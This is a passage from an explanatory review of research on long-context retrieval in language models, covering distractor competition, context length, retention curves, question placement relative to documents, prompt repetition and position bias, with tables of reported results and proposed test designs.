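| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 62.8 | −11.3 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −4.7 | −11.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3 | −5.5 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.3 | −7.9 |

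The column for 3,750 tokens is the most relevant to tests with separate documents, because 25 Wikipedia passages are about that long. At that length, the losses ranged from 1.7 to 11.3 points, even though the gap contained nothing for the model to read. If adding 25 passages to a prompt lowers accuracy by 5 points, a tester therefore can't assume that any of them confused the model.

The distance between the evidence and the question does not seem to explain everything either. When the researchers put whitespace before the evidence, so that it sat right next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. However, the models could attend to the whitespace, so this was not a pure test of length like the masked version.

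Larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o stayed at 100% on the addition task and lost 7.0 points on school mathematics, 3.1 on programming and 1.0 on multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics. The published results for Claude are hard to interpret because the same four numbers appear for two different tasks.

Du and colleagues showed that length can lower accuracy without competing text, at least in small models. But their tasks mostly required reasoning or calculation, and they added length with long runs of blank tokens, which models don't normally read. Length may affect accuracy less when the answer is a name in one passage. Testers therefore can't subtract the drop measured in this experiment from the results of a document test.

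### Competition between passages

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, kept the number of excerpts fixed and varied how strongly the others competed with the gold one. Their questions came from SQuAD, a reading test in which each answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. Every prompt had 20 excerpts of about 50 words each, with the gold excerpt in a random position.

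In the hard version, the other 19 excerpts were those BM25 ranked highest for the question. In the control version, the researchers kept four of these and replaced the other 15 with excerpts from much further down the ranking. They removed any distractor that contained the answer. Using real excerpts is better than using blank filler because the model still has to read 20 pieces of ordinary prose.

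| Model | Prompt | Exact match (%) | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Gold only | 52.5 | 0.704 |
| Phi-2 | 19 hard distractors | 24.5 | 0.459 |
| Phi-2 | 4 hard, 15 distant | 30.5 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gold only | 51.5 | 0.683 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19 hard distractors | 22.0 | 0.387 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 hard, 15 distant | 26.5 | 0.455 |

Replacing the 15 distractors recovered about 23% of the lost F1 score for both models. Exact match rose by 6.0 points for Phi-2 (95% interval 1.0 to 11.0) and 4.5 for Qwen (−0.5 to 9.5), so Qwen's gain could be due to chance. Answer inclusion rose by 7.0 points for Phi-2 and 9.0 for Qwen, and both intervals exclude zero.

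Competition may have caused more than a quarter of the loss, and length or number less than the remaining three quarters, because the control prompt still contained four hard distractors and the distant excerpts may also have competed a little. How much this matters depends on whether the damage from hard distractors builds up steadily or comes mostly from the first few.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tested exactly this. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with passages of 100 to 150 tokens and varied the share that were hard distractors. The remaining passages were either random Wikipedia text or a few simple sentences repeated over and over. Their measure was the drop ratio:

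drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% hard − accuracy at 10% hard) / (accuracy at 0% hard − accuracy at 100% hard)

If every hard distractor contributed equally to the total loss, the first tenth of them would cause a tenth of it, a ratio of 0.1. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions at 128,000 tokens, the ratio was 0.58. Ratios well above 0.1 appeared in most combinations of model, dataset and length.

Gao and colleagues explain this with a simple model of attention. Suppose that each hard passage attracts 50 times as much attention as an easy one, and that the prompt is long. If p is the share of hard distractors, the gold passage's attention, compared with its level at p = 0, is about

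1 / (1 + 49p)

The gold passage keeps 17% of its original attention at p = 0.1 and 2% at p = 1. The first tenth of the hard distractors therefore removes 83% of the attention, and the rest remove only another 15 percentage points. Attention is not the same as accuracy, but this pattern fits the results.

The single-drop metaphor is a little misleading because a 128,000-token prompt holds roughly a thousand such passages, so the first tenth is about a hundred hard distractors. An ordinary test with 20 or 30 documents lies entirely within the steep part of the curve.

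In the control by Repantis and colleagues, 4 of the 19 distractors (21%) were still hard excerpts. If the first few hard excerpts cause most of the damage, the 23% recovery probably understates the effect of competition. A control with no hard distractors would be more informative.

However, when Repantis and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen with excerpts of 80 words instead of 50, the gain in exact match disappeared and the gain in F1 shrank from 0.068 to 0.020. They suggest that longer excerpts gave the model more context for telling passages apart. The test shows that competition can matter at a fixed length, but it covered only two small models, one dataset and one retriever, so it doesn't show how much competition matters in general.

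### Testing all three effects together

A tester can combine these designs by giving the same questions in four kinds of prompt, each with the gold document in the same place:

| Prompt | Separate documents | Length in tokens | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 1 | 150 | None |
| Gold with neutral filler | 1 | 3,000 | None |
| Gold with 19 random documents | 20 | 3,000 | Low |
| Gold with 19 hard distractors | 20 | 3,000 | High |

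The drop from the first row to the second estimates the effect of length, and the drop from the third to the fourth estimates the effect of competition. The difference between the second and third rows is harder to interpret, because random documents add meaningful text as well as more sources. The tester should run the whole set at least twice, with the gold document first in one run and in the middle in another, since the 2023 results show that how much extra documents lower performance can depend on its position.

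### Retention curves

A retention curve shows how much of a model's gold-only performance remains as hard distractors accumulate. Repantis and colleagues define it as

R(H) = M(H) / M(0)

where M is any score, such as exact match, and H is the number of hard distractors. They also define a half-life, the smallest tested H at which retention is 0.5 or less.

One experiment tested Qwen2.5-1.5B with 0, 19, 39 and 79 hard distractors of 80 words each. Between 0 and 79 distractors, exact match fell from 31.0% to 24.0% (a retention of 0.77) and F1 fell from 0.575 to 0.411 (a retention of 0.71). Distractors from a neural retriever gave nearly the same results.

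Because neither curve reached 0.5, the researchers report the half-life as "greater than 79". Statisticians call such a value right-censored, as when a medical study ends before some patients have recovered. Extending the curve to report a specific number would be a mistake, since the curve may level off before it reaches 0.5.

Another problem with the half-life is that it ignores what the model can answer without documents. GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) scored 88.6% with the gold document alone and 56.0% closed-book. Even if distractors made the documents useless and the model fell back on its memory, its retention would be 0.63. A tester could then report a very long half-life for a model that no longer benefited from the documents.

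Subtracting the floor from both scores fixes this:

corrected retention = (M(H) − floor) / (M(0) − floor)

With thirty documents and the gold document in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo's ordinary retention was 0.57, but its corrected retention, which uses closed-book accuracy as the floor, was −0.16. The model was therefore less accurate than it was with no documents, although the ordinary figure could be read as meaning that more than half of the benefit remained. With the gold document first, ordinary retention was 0.83 and corrected retention was 0.53.

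A half-life also depends on the score, the retriever, the length of the passages and the position of the gold document. Qwen's gold-only exact match was 31.0% with 80-word excerpts and 51.5% with 50-word ones, so two curves for the same model may start at different points. Publishing the whole curve avoids most of these difficulties.

### A mathematical limit on accuracy

Ghaffari and colleagues derive a limit on how accurate a model can be when many distractors compete for its attention. They treat attention as a contest in which every document gets a score:

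1. The gold document's score can't exceed a fixed value, γ.
2. Each distractor's score is random, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. If any distractor scores above a threshold, the gold document receives less than a minimum share of attention, ρ.
4. When that happens, the model's accuracy is no higher than a base level, a₀, such as the accuracy of guessing.

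The threshold is γ + τ log((1 − ρ)/ρ), where τ controls how strongly attention favours the highest scores. Dividing the threshold by σ gives t, the number of standard deviations by which a distractor must exceed the average to do harm. The probability that one distractor stays below the threshold is Φ(t), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of t. The probability that N independent distractors all stay below it is Φ(t) multiplied by itself N times. Accuracy A therefore satisfies

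(A − a₀) / (1 − a₀) ≤ Φ(t)^N

The left side is accuracy above chance, as a share of the most that is possible. For t = 3, a single distractor has only about a 0.13% probability of doing harm, but the risk adds up:

| Effective distractors | Highest possible accuracy above chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 |

The limit falls to one half at about 513 distractors, but a modest increase in the gold document's advantage would prevent this. To keep the limit at 0.99 with 1,000 distractors instead of 10, t has to rise only from 3 to about 4.2. For large N, the required advantage grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 log N).

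The result depends on all four assumptions. Real distractors are not independent, since two passages about the same singer may mislead a model in the same way. Models have many attention heads and layers, so one head or layer can recover what another misses. The formula has no term for position, so it can't explain why the same distractors hurt performance more when the gold document is in the middle.

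N counts only the effective distractors, those with a realistic chance of outscoring the gold document. Gemma-3-4B-IT answered every question correctly when the researchers hid one code among 400 unrelated sentences, which means few if any of those sentences were effective distractors. But nobody can measure N directly, and a tester who chooses it after seeing the results can make the formula fit almost any decline.

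Ghaffari and colleagues checked some of the assumptions by measuring Gemma's attention scores for 20, 50 and 100 distractor sentences. The scores were not normally distributed at any of the three sizes, and with 100 sentences they were not independent. The average highest score was close to √(2 log N) with 20 and 100 sentences but about 50% above it with 50. The researchers therefore treat the formula as a way to think about failures, not as a prediction for a particular model.

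The accuracy tests provide little support for the formula. GPT-4o had to find one fact in a passage of 100 to 1,000 sentences that also contained decoys with other values. It got 10 out of 10 right with 100 sentences and 8 out of 10 at each of the three larger sizes. The best-fitting curve had a base accuracy of 78%, far higher than guessing among several decoys would give.

In another test, the researchers hid a code among 50 other sentences and replaced some of those with decoys. Each decoy had the same wording as the true sentence and a different number. Accuracy collapsed after the first few decoys, which looks like strong evidence of competition. But if only the number differs, nothing in the prompt shows which code is the right one. The last row below gives the accuracy of choosing at random among the identical sentences (in percent):

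| Decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's accuracy | 100 | 67 | 33 | 40 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Random choice | 100 | 50 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

With 15 trials per column, the two rows are hard to tell apart. Gemma may have found all the candidates and then guessed, which is the best any reader could do. A distractor has to be wrong for a reason that a careful reader could find in the prompt. Having a person answer a sample of the questions would reveal distractors that don't meet this requirement.

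### Tests on newer models

The best-known recent test is *Context Rot* (2025) by Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI systems. It covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The researchers inserted into a long text a sentence about the best writing advice from a college classmate, then asked what the advice was. They then added one or four distractors, such as advice from a professor or the worst advice from the classmate. Unlike Gemma's decoys, each of these differs from the right answer on a detail that the question specifies.

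One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The loss grew with the length of the text, and some distractors were much more harmful than others. When the models failed, Claude models more often responded that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

In a related test without distractors, Chroma tried 11 positions for the planted sentence and found no notable differences. This fits with other planted-sentence tests, which are often too easy to show a position effect. The distractor experiment used only one planted sentence and four distractors for each of two topics, so it is stronger evidence that distractors still have an effect than of how large that effect is.

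The kind of competition can matter more than the amount of text. Ghaffari and colleagues gave models 300 short records about fictional characters, always totaling about 20,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly when the other records were about unrelated objects. When every record had the same format as the gold record but named a different character, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Claude's result comes from only 36 valid responses, because many of its calls failed, and GPT-4.1's drop was two answers out of 60. Records about characters with the same surname reduced accuracy less.

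The same researchers tested GPT-4.1 on much longer lists. They asked 100 questions, each needing facts from two documents, and added distractors until the prompt reached 512,000 tokens. They also tried a filter that used BM25 to keep only 16 documents. The last two columns cover only the questions for which the filter kept both supporting documents (exact match in percent):

| Tokens | Typical number of documents | All questions, no filter | Evidence kept, no filter | Evidence kept, 16 documents |
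|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 29 | 66 | 66.0 | 68.1 |
| 32,000 | 232 | 65 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| 128,000 | 930 | 59 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
| 512,000 | 3,711 | 57 | 59.5 | 70.9 |

Going from 29 documents to 232 made almost no difference, unlike with the models of 2023. At the greatest length, a filter that kept only 16 of thousands of documents lost some of the evidence for 21 of the 100 questions. On the other 79, GPT-4.1 did 11.4 points better with the 16 documents than with thousands, a difference of only nine questions. Over all 100 questions, the filter's advantage was 2 points (95% interval −6 to 10), which again shows the trade-off between finding the answer and adding distractors. Keeping 192 documents instead of 16 cut the loss of evidence to 7% of questions and raised the advantage to 7 points (0 to 14).

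Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with long prompts and removing text. One of the tests was BABILong, which scatters simple facts, such as who carried the milk to the kitchen, through passages from novels. Arjmandi cut the prompts to a quarter of their length while keeping every fact. The table shows accuracy on 240 questions, in percent:

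| Model | Full prompt | A quarter of the length, all facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 |

The two smaller Claude models improved significantly, but the changes for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were small enough to be due to chance. Irrelevant text seems to lower the stronger models' scores only slightly at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. Haiku and Sonnet may have scored low partly because the first line of the response had to match the answer exactly.

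Text from novels is easy to tell apart from facts about milk and kitchens, so this doesn't show that strong models can ignore hard distractors. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* also tested three distractor conditions, and all three significantly lowered accuracy in paired tests after correction for multiple comparisons.

Arjmandi also cut prompts to a quarter of their length by removing the middle, and GPT-5.5's score fell by 61.3 points. Fewer than 1% of the shortened prompts still contained all the facts, so the drop doesn't show that the model needs long prompts. Studies that vary document count by removing documents should check that the evidence for every question remains.

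## Placing the question before, after or on both sides of the documents

Liu and colleagues put the question after the documents in their main experiments, and many later tests kept that layout. A tester can also put the question before the documents, or in both places. Moving or repeating the question leaves the evidence in the prompt unchanged, but it can change how the model processes that evidence.

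Moving the question can raise or lower accuracy at every document position, which changes the average, or it can help at some positions more than others, which changes primacy and recency. Most studies of question placement measure only the average, so they can show which layout produces more right answers but not whether that layout makes a model less sensitive to document order.

### What each layout lets a model compute

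Under causal attention, a token's representation depends only on the text up to that token. Take the question about the first Nobel Prize in Physics, with twenty passages. In a question-last prompt, the model works in this order:

1. It encodes the passages. The list of laureates gets the same representation whether the question turns out to be about the first physics prize or the number of Swedish winners.
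2. It encodes the question, whose tokens can draw on all twenty passages.
3. It generates the answer, which can draw on the passages and on the question just before it.

The model therefore can't single out Röntgen's name while encoding the list. It has to identify the relevant passage while processing the few tokens of the question and answer.

In a question-first prompt, the model can encode the name as a likely answer as soon as it reaches that token span. But it encodes the question without any information from the passages, and nearly 3,000 tokens separate the question from the answer. With the question on both sides, the model can use the first copy when it encodes the passages, and when it answers, it can use a second copy encoded with information from the passages.

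| Layout | Can the documents draw on the question? | Can the question draw on the documents? | What stands between the question and the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-last | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Question-first | Yes | No | All the documents |
| Both sides | Yes, on the first copy | Yes, in the second copy | Nothing after the second copy |

A model may not use all the information that a layout makes available to it. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, studied this in models that answer questions about images. An image enters such a model as hundreds of tokens, so it is comparable to the documents in a text prompt. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.1% with the question after the image and 27.0% with the question before it.

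Putting the question first changed how the model encoded the image. The researchers translated the representation of each patch of a photo into the closest word. When the question was whether an adult was chasing a child, words such as "boy" and "running" were replaced by "chase" and "ahead", but the model still answered wrongly.

To find out why, the researchers blocked the answer position from attending directly to the question. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points in the question-last layout but did not fall in the question-first layout, where the model had barely used the question to answer even without the block. Repeating the question after the image recovered most of the lost accuracy.

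The blocking experiment is good evidence that a question can shape how a model encodes later material yet have little direct influence on the answer, but it covers only one model and uses images rather than text. Gemma-3-27B, another model in the study, did about equally well with the question before or after the image.

### Average accuracy with one passage

With text, too, models usually answer more accurately when the question comes last. In *It Is Not About What You Say*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) tested nine models of up to 13 billion parameters on three reading datasets, with inputs of at most 512 tokens. Accuracy averaged 49.9% with the passage first and 36.4% with the question first. The gap was largest for GPT-J, an open model, which scored 64.5% with the passage first and 33.3% with the question first on questions from Google searches. In two cases, both on a deliberately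 difficult dataset, putting the question first improved accuracy by about one percentage point.

The prompt format may have widened the gap. The question-first prompt ended with the passage, without a cue such as "Answer:". Several of the models, including GPT-J, had no training in following instructions, so they may have continued the passage instead of answering. Answer inclusion was also a rough measure of correctness. It gave Llama 2 only 58.1%, but when the researchers read 100 of the model's responses to passage-first prompts, they judged 82% to be correct. This error could have affected the comparison if the wording of responses differed between layouts.

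Ok and Lee ended both of their multiple-choice layouts with the same line, which prompted the model for one of four letters. The passage-first layout still scored 14.7 points higher on average. The gap was 6 to 7 points on the two datasets with passages of about 70 tokens, and 21 to 25 points on the two with passages of about 195 and 305 tokens.

They attribute this difference to passage length, but the datasets also differed in difficulty. With the passage first, models averaged 94% on one short-passage dataset and only 39% on the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A large gap was less likely on either because the scores were so close to the maximum or to chance. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would have to lengthen the passages while keeping the same questions.

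Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the effect of layout, because a passage at the end cannot influence how the model encodes the question or the options. Ok and Lee also tested ten models on SQuAD questions without answer options. Token F1 averaged 61.2 with the passage first, 49.5 with the question first and 17.3 with no passage, so the models did use a passage that followed the question, but less well than one that preceded it.

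The multiple-choice gap also appeared in Gemini 3 Flash, a recent commercial model. With its built-in reasoning turned off, the model scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with the passage last. When the prompt asked it to reason step by step, the scores were 92.9% and 90.9%, and the gap fell from 11.8 points to 2.0. Reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt, so they can draw on both the passage and the options.

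### Average accuracy with longer inputs and several documents

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2023), in *Giraffe*, compared the two layouts at six lengths. They took LLaMA-13B, an early open model with a window of 2,048 tokens, stretched its window to about 32,000 tokens, and asked it about Wikipedia articles. One set of questions had ordinary short answers. The other had numerical answers, which the researchers replaced with false numbers throughout the article so that the model could not answer from memory. The table gives accuracy in percent:

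| Approximate tokens | Ordinary, question first | Ordinary, question last | Altered numbers, question first | Altered numbers, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27 | 47 | 70 | 69 |
| 3,800 | 24 | 44 | 63 | 73 |
| 7,500 | 24 | 45 | 61 | 70 |
| 15,000 | 40 | 48 | 68 | 68 |
| 24,000 | 10 | 42 | 14 | 56 |
| 32,000 | 4 | 20 | 15 | 18 |

On ordinary questions, putting the question last worked better at every length. On altered numbers, the layouts were about equal at 2,000 and 15,000 tokens, so the advantage depended on the kind of question as well as the length. At 24,000 tokens, the model nearly failed with the question first but not with it last. At 32,000 tokens, the model did badly on altered numbers in both layouts, so the small gap between them doesn't mean that layout had stopped mattering.

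Ok and Lee tested separate documents by giving ten models a gold passage followed by four passages that BM25 had retrieved for the same question. Token F1 averaged 39.9 with the question last and 24.7 with the question first. All ten models did worse with the question first, by 3.2 to 33.4 points.

This result is convincing in direction but not in size. In the question-last layout, Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.2, less than half the 51.5 of the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. The larger model may have given longer answers, which token F1 penalizes. The gold passage was also the first passage in both layouts, and the gap between the layouts could be larger or smaller if the gold passage were in the middle.

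### What developers recommend

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers current models such as Claude Fable 5.2, recommends putting long documents near the top of the prompt, above the question, instructions and examples. The advice applies to inputs of 20,000 tokens or more.

In June 2026, Anthropic's guide also stated that putting questions at the end could improve response quality by up to 30% in tests, especially with complex inputs containing several documents. It gave no details of the tests. The 30% figure was the best case, so the typical gain may have been much smaller. The same sentence appeared in Anthropic's advice in October 2025, on a page that described the context window of Claude 3 models, so the figure may come from models that are now out of date.

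OpenAI's help page on prompting recommends putting instructions at the beginning, whereas Anthropic recommends putting them below long documents. OpenAI's advice is compatible with putting the question at the end, because an instruction such as "use only the search results" is separate from the question. The 2023 test put the instruction first and the question last.

None of this advice covers how accuracy varies with a document's position. A developer who follows it may get better answers on average and still have a model that misses documents in the middle.

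### The shape of the position curve

Liu and colleagues also tried putting the question on both sides of the documents. For key-value retrieval, they put the key before and after the list, and every model became nearly perfect at all three list lengths.

The same change had little effect on accuracy for questions about documents. Accuracy rose slightly when the gold document was first and fell slightly when it was elsewhere. Primacy bias therefore increased a little, even though the change was meant to make the models less sensitive to position.

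One possible reason for the difference is that a model that has already processed an exact key can identify the matching pair when it reaches it. With hard distractors, many passages partly match the question, so having the question early may not be enough to pick out the right one. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Behera and colleagues measured primacy and recency in three layouts on 200 questions, using a state-space model (in points):

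| Layout | Primacy | Recency |
|---|---|---|
| Question-last | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Question-first | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Both sides | 10.3 | Not reported |

A model that had no primacy effect showed one when the question was placed on both sides of the documents. The change was in the same direction as the small one in 2023 but much larger. The primacy effect alone doesn't show whether the extra copy of the question helped when the gold document was first or hurt when it was in the middle.

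The reported differences have no confidence intervals. Scaling the intervals from the study's main test to 200 questions gives a margin of error of very roughly 4 points for a change in primacy and 5.5 for a change in recency. By that estimate, chance is unlikely to explain the 10.3-point rise in primacy, but the 6-point fall in recency is close to the margin. The prompt variants also changed more than one property at a time, so question placement may not be the only cause.

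If the fall in recency is real, it would suggest that being near the question mattered more for this model than being near the end of the prompt. The last document is closest to the answer in both prompt orders. It is also closest to the question when the question comes last, but furthest from it when the question comes first.

The curve may also have been flatter because accuracy was lower with the question first. Testing each layout with no gold document and with only the gold document would show whether accuracy had less room to vary with position.

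The *Giraffe* experiments show why every answer position needs to be tested in every layout. Pal and colleagues found a clear recency effect at 24,000 tokens. On ordinary questions, accuracy was 40% when the answer was in the last tenth of the article and 20% when it was in the middle. But they reported results by answer location and by question location separately, so the published averages don't show whether the recency effect came mainly from the question-last prompts or appeared in both layouts.

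### Why studies of repetition disagree

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested the effect of sending models the entire prompt twice. It covered seven commercial and open models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, on seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice and ran in two layouts, for 70 tests in all.

Without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and significantly reduced it in none. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1 on McNemar's test), but chance would produce only about seven significant results, divided between gains and losses. When the prompt asked models to reason step by step, there were five gains, one loss and 22 ties, which is not far from what chance would produce.

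Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, found no significant benefit from repeating only the question. They tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on 500 questions from each of three reading datasets. When the question appeared one, three or five times after the passage, accuracy averaged over models and datasets was 73.7%, 73.8% and 73.5%, respectively. With the question on both sides of the passage, it was 73.1%.

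These results are compatible if repetition helps only when the new copy can use information that the original could not. A question placed after a passage can already attend to the whole passage, as can any further copy of the question, but the passage still can't attend to the question. If the whole prompt is repeated, every part of the second copy, including the passage, can attend to everything in the first.

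Two other findings fit this explanation. Leviathan and colleagues saw larger gains when the answer options came before the question than after it. Accuracy also rose when Ok and Lee repeated the options after the passage, which gave the second copy access to text that the first copy lacked.

But this explanation is incomplete, because accuracy on the reading datasets didn't improve even with the question on both sides, when the model processes the passage with the question already in context. The task seems to matter as well. The most striking gain from repeating the prompt came when models had to name the 25th person in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.3% to 97.3%. To do this in one pass, a model would have to keep track of each name's position before seeing that the question was about positions. Finding a phrase in a short Wikipedia passage probably requires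 keeping track of less in advance.

The reading test also had less room for improvement. On SQuAD, the five models already scored between 90% and 99% when the question appeared once, after the passage. 500 questions are also too few to rule out gains of a few points on any one dataset. The near-identical averages make a large general benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

Leviathan and colleagues added periods to the original prompt until it was as long as the repeated one, and accuracy did not improve. Extra length is therefore unlikely to explain the gains from repeating the prompt.

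A tester could compare the remaining explanations by giving the same questions in five prompts:

| Prompt | Compare it with | What a gain would show |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, question | – | – |
| Documents, question, question | Documents, question | Repeating the question helps by itself |
| Question, documents, question | Documents, question, question | It helps to encode the documents after the question |
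| Documents, question, documents, question | Question, documents, question | A second copy of the documents adds something more |
| Documents, question, padding | Documents, question | Extra length helps by itself |

The second and third prompts contain the same text, so any difference in their results must come from the order of the text. The fourth prompt contains the gold document twice, so its position means its place within each copy of the documents. Running all four prompts on both a list task and ordinary documents would show whether the conflicting results come from the type of repetition or from the task.

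Any such test should treat reasoning as a separate condition. Repetition and step-by-step reasoning both give the model later tokens that can draw on the whole prompt, which probably explains why repetition adds little when a model reasons. Testers can't turn reasoning off on some recent models. Anthropic's guide lists Claude Fable 5.2 among these, though the model determines how much to reason about each request. Results from tests without reasoning may not apply to such models.

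### Measuring layout and position together

To measure both effects, a tester can place the gold document in five positions in each of the three layouts. This gives 15 prompts per question, all with the same documents and the same distractor order. The following invented results are for twenty documents (accuracy in percent, with primacy and recency in points):

| Layout | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Mean | Primacy | Recency |
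|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-last | 70 | 62 | 60 | 62 | 68 | 64.4 | 10 | 8 |
| Question-first | 60 | 52 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 52.6 | 10 | 1 |
| Both sides | 76 | 63 | 60 | 61 | 66 | 65.2 | 16 | 6 |

Here, moving the question to the front lowers the mean by 11.8 points but leaves primacy unchanged. Putting it on both sides hardly changes the mean but raises primacy by 6 points. The second copy of the question would therefore appear to help if the gold document always came first and to hurt if it always came last.

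The prompts should differ only in where the question appears. The question should be worded identically in all three layouts, and each layout should end with the same cue, such as "Answer:", so that the model doesn't continue the last document. Instructions and examples should also stay in the same place. In an early test of Claude 2, Anthropic found that adding examples seemed to reduce recall of information at the very end of a document, and suggested that this was because the examples had increased the distance between that information and the answer.

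Each layout needs its own no-gold and gold-only scores, which adds six prompts per question. Another useful control puts an unrelated question of similar length before the documents and the real question after them. If this changes the curve as much as repeating the real question does, the change is caused by the extra text at the start, not its meaning.

Counting the failed responses in each layout, such as empty or truncated ones, would show whether the prompt format causes part of the gap. Reading a few dozen responses from each would probably have shown whether GPT-J was continuing its passages.

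To compare average scores between two layouts, the tester averages each question's scores over the five positions in each layout and subtracts one mean from the other. To compare how scores vary with position, the tester subtracts primacy in one layout from primacy in the other, and does the same for recency. A paired bootstrap that resamples whole questions estimates the uncertainty of all these differences.

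Detecting a change in the shape of the position curve takes more data than detecting a change in average accuracy. At the flip rate from the earlier sample-size example, detecting a 5-point change in primacy would take about 1,100 questions, or 16,500 responses across five positions and three question placements. Testing only the first, middle and last positions would reduce this to 9,900 responses but could miss a low point elsewhere.

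### Reusing the documents

Placing the question last saves computation when many people ask about the same documents. The representations of the documents don't depend on text that comes after them, so a system can compute them once, then store and reuse them for every question (caching). If the question comes first, the representations depend on it, and the system has to recompute them for each new question.

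Suppose that users ask 100 questions, each 50 tokens long, about a 20,000-token contract:

| Layout | Input tokens to process for 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Question-last, with caching | 25,000 |
| Question-first | 2,005,000 |
| Both sides | 2,010,000 |
| Whole prompt twice, with caching | 2,030,000 |

The real saving is smaller than a factor of 80, because the model still has to attend to the stored tokens when it answers, and storing them takes memory. But for a fixed set of documents, repeating the question adds less computation than processing the documents again for each new question.

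Caching works only while the text before the question stays exactly the same. If a retriever selects different documents for each question, or puts the same ones in a different order, a system can reuse only the part of the prompt before the first change. In that case, adding a second copy of the question means processing only a few more tokens.

Repeating the whole prompt roughly doubles the input. Leviathan and colleagues found that the repetition did not noticeably delay responses in most of their tests, but it slowed the Claude models on very long requests. A prompt that fills more than half of the context window can't be repeated in full.

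## How the curve changes with input length and newer models

The first tests of position bias used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, and many models did worst when the answer was in the middle. InfiniteBench, a 2024 benchmark with inputs of around 100,000 tokens, did not show this pattern. That was surprising because a longer input gives a model more text to search for the answer. The tests also used different models and tasks, so length was only one possible explanation.

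Veseli and colleagues suggested that both results could be right if the shape of the curve depends on how full the context window is. They measured fullness as relative input length, which is the length of the input divided by the longest input the model accepts. A 4,000-token prompt has a relative length of 0.5 for a model with an 8,000-token window and about 0.03 for one with a 128,000-token window.

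They tested six open models, two for each of three window sizes, at relative lengths of 0.06, 0.12, 0.25, 0.38, 0.5, 0.75 and 1:

| Window (tokens) | Models | Shortest input | Half the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Llama-3-70B, Gemma-2-27B | 500 | 4,000 |
| 32,000 | Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B | 1,900 | 16,000 |
| 128,000 | Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.3-70B | 7,700 | 64,000 |

The four datasets had 100 items each. One compared people ("Julie is younger than Julian. Samantha is younger than Julie"), one described who was in which room, one gave facts and a rule to apply to them, and one followed objects as someone moved them between boxes. Short passages containing these statements appeared at the start, middle or end of the input, and irrelevant text filled the rest. The people and objects were invented, so models could not answer from memory. Every question had a yes-or-no answer, so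 guessing would score about 50%.

When the input filled up to half the context window, all six models did worse if the passage was in the middle. Averaged over models and datasets, the combined drop from the two ends (LiMi) was largest when the input filled about 38% of the window for fact-finding questions and about 25% for reasoning questions. Primacy fell steeply beyond half the window and went below zero on fact-finding questions. Recency grew until the window was half full, then stayed about level. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions when the passage was at the end, less well when it was in the middle and worst when it was at the start.

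Accuracy fell at the start but held up at the end, so a fall to the level of guessing at every position can't explain why the drop in the middle vanished.

The trends were the same with evenly spaced input lengths and with a smaller Llama model. Veseli and colleagues also ran a test closer to the one from 2023, using 100 questions about obscure facts. They chose questions that a set of models failed without documents but answered correctly with the right Wikipedia page, then combined that page with irrelevant ones. Accuracy again fell as the input grew when the right page was near the start, and the drop in accuracy when it was in the middle was clearest in short inputs.

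Each model has only one window size, so a longer input always fills more of the window, and only a comparison between models can separate the two effects. The best comparison is between Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, which have the same number of parameters. At roughly 8,000 tokens, Llama-3-70B's window is full and it does worst with text early in the input, whereas Llama-3.1-70B's window is 6% full and it still does worst with text in the middle. This supports the idea that how full the window is matters more than the number of tokens, though the two models also differ in their training.

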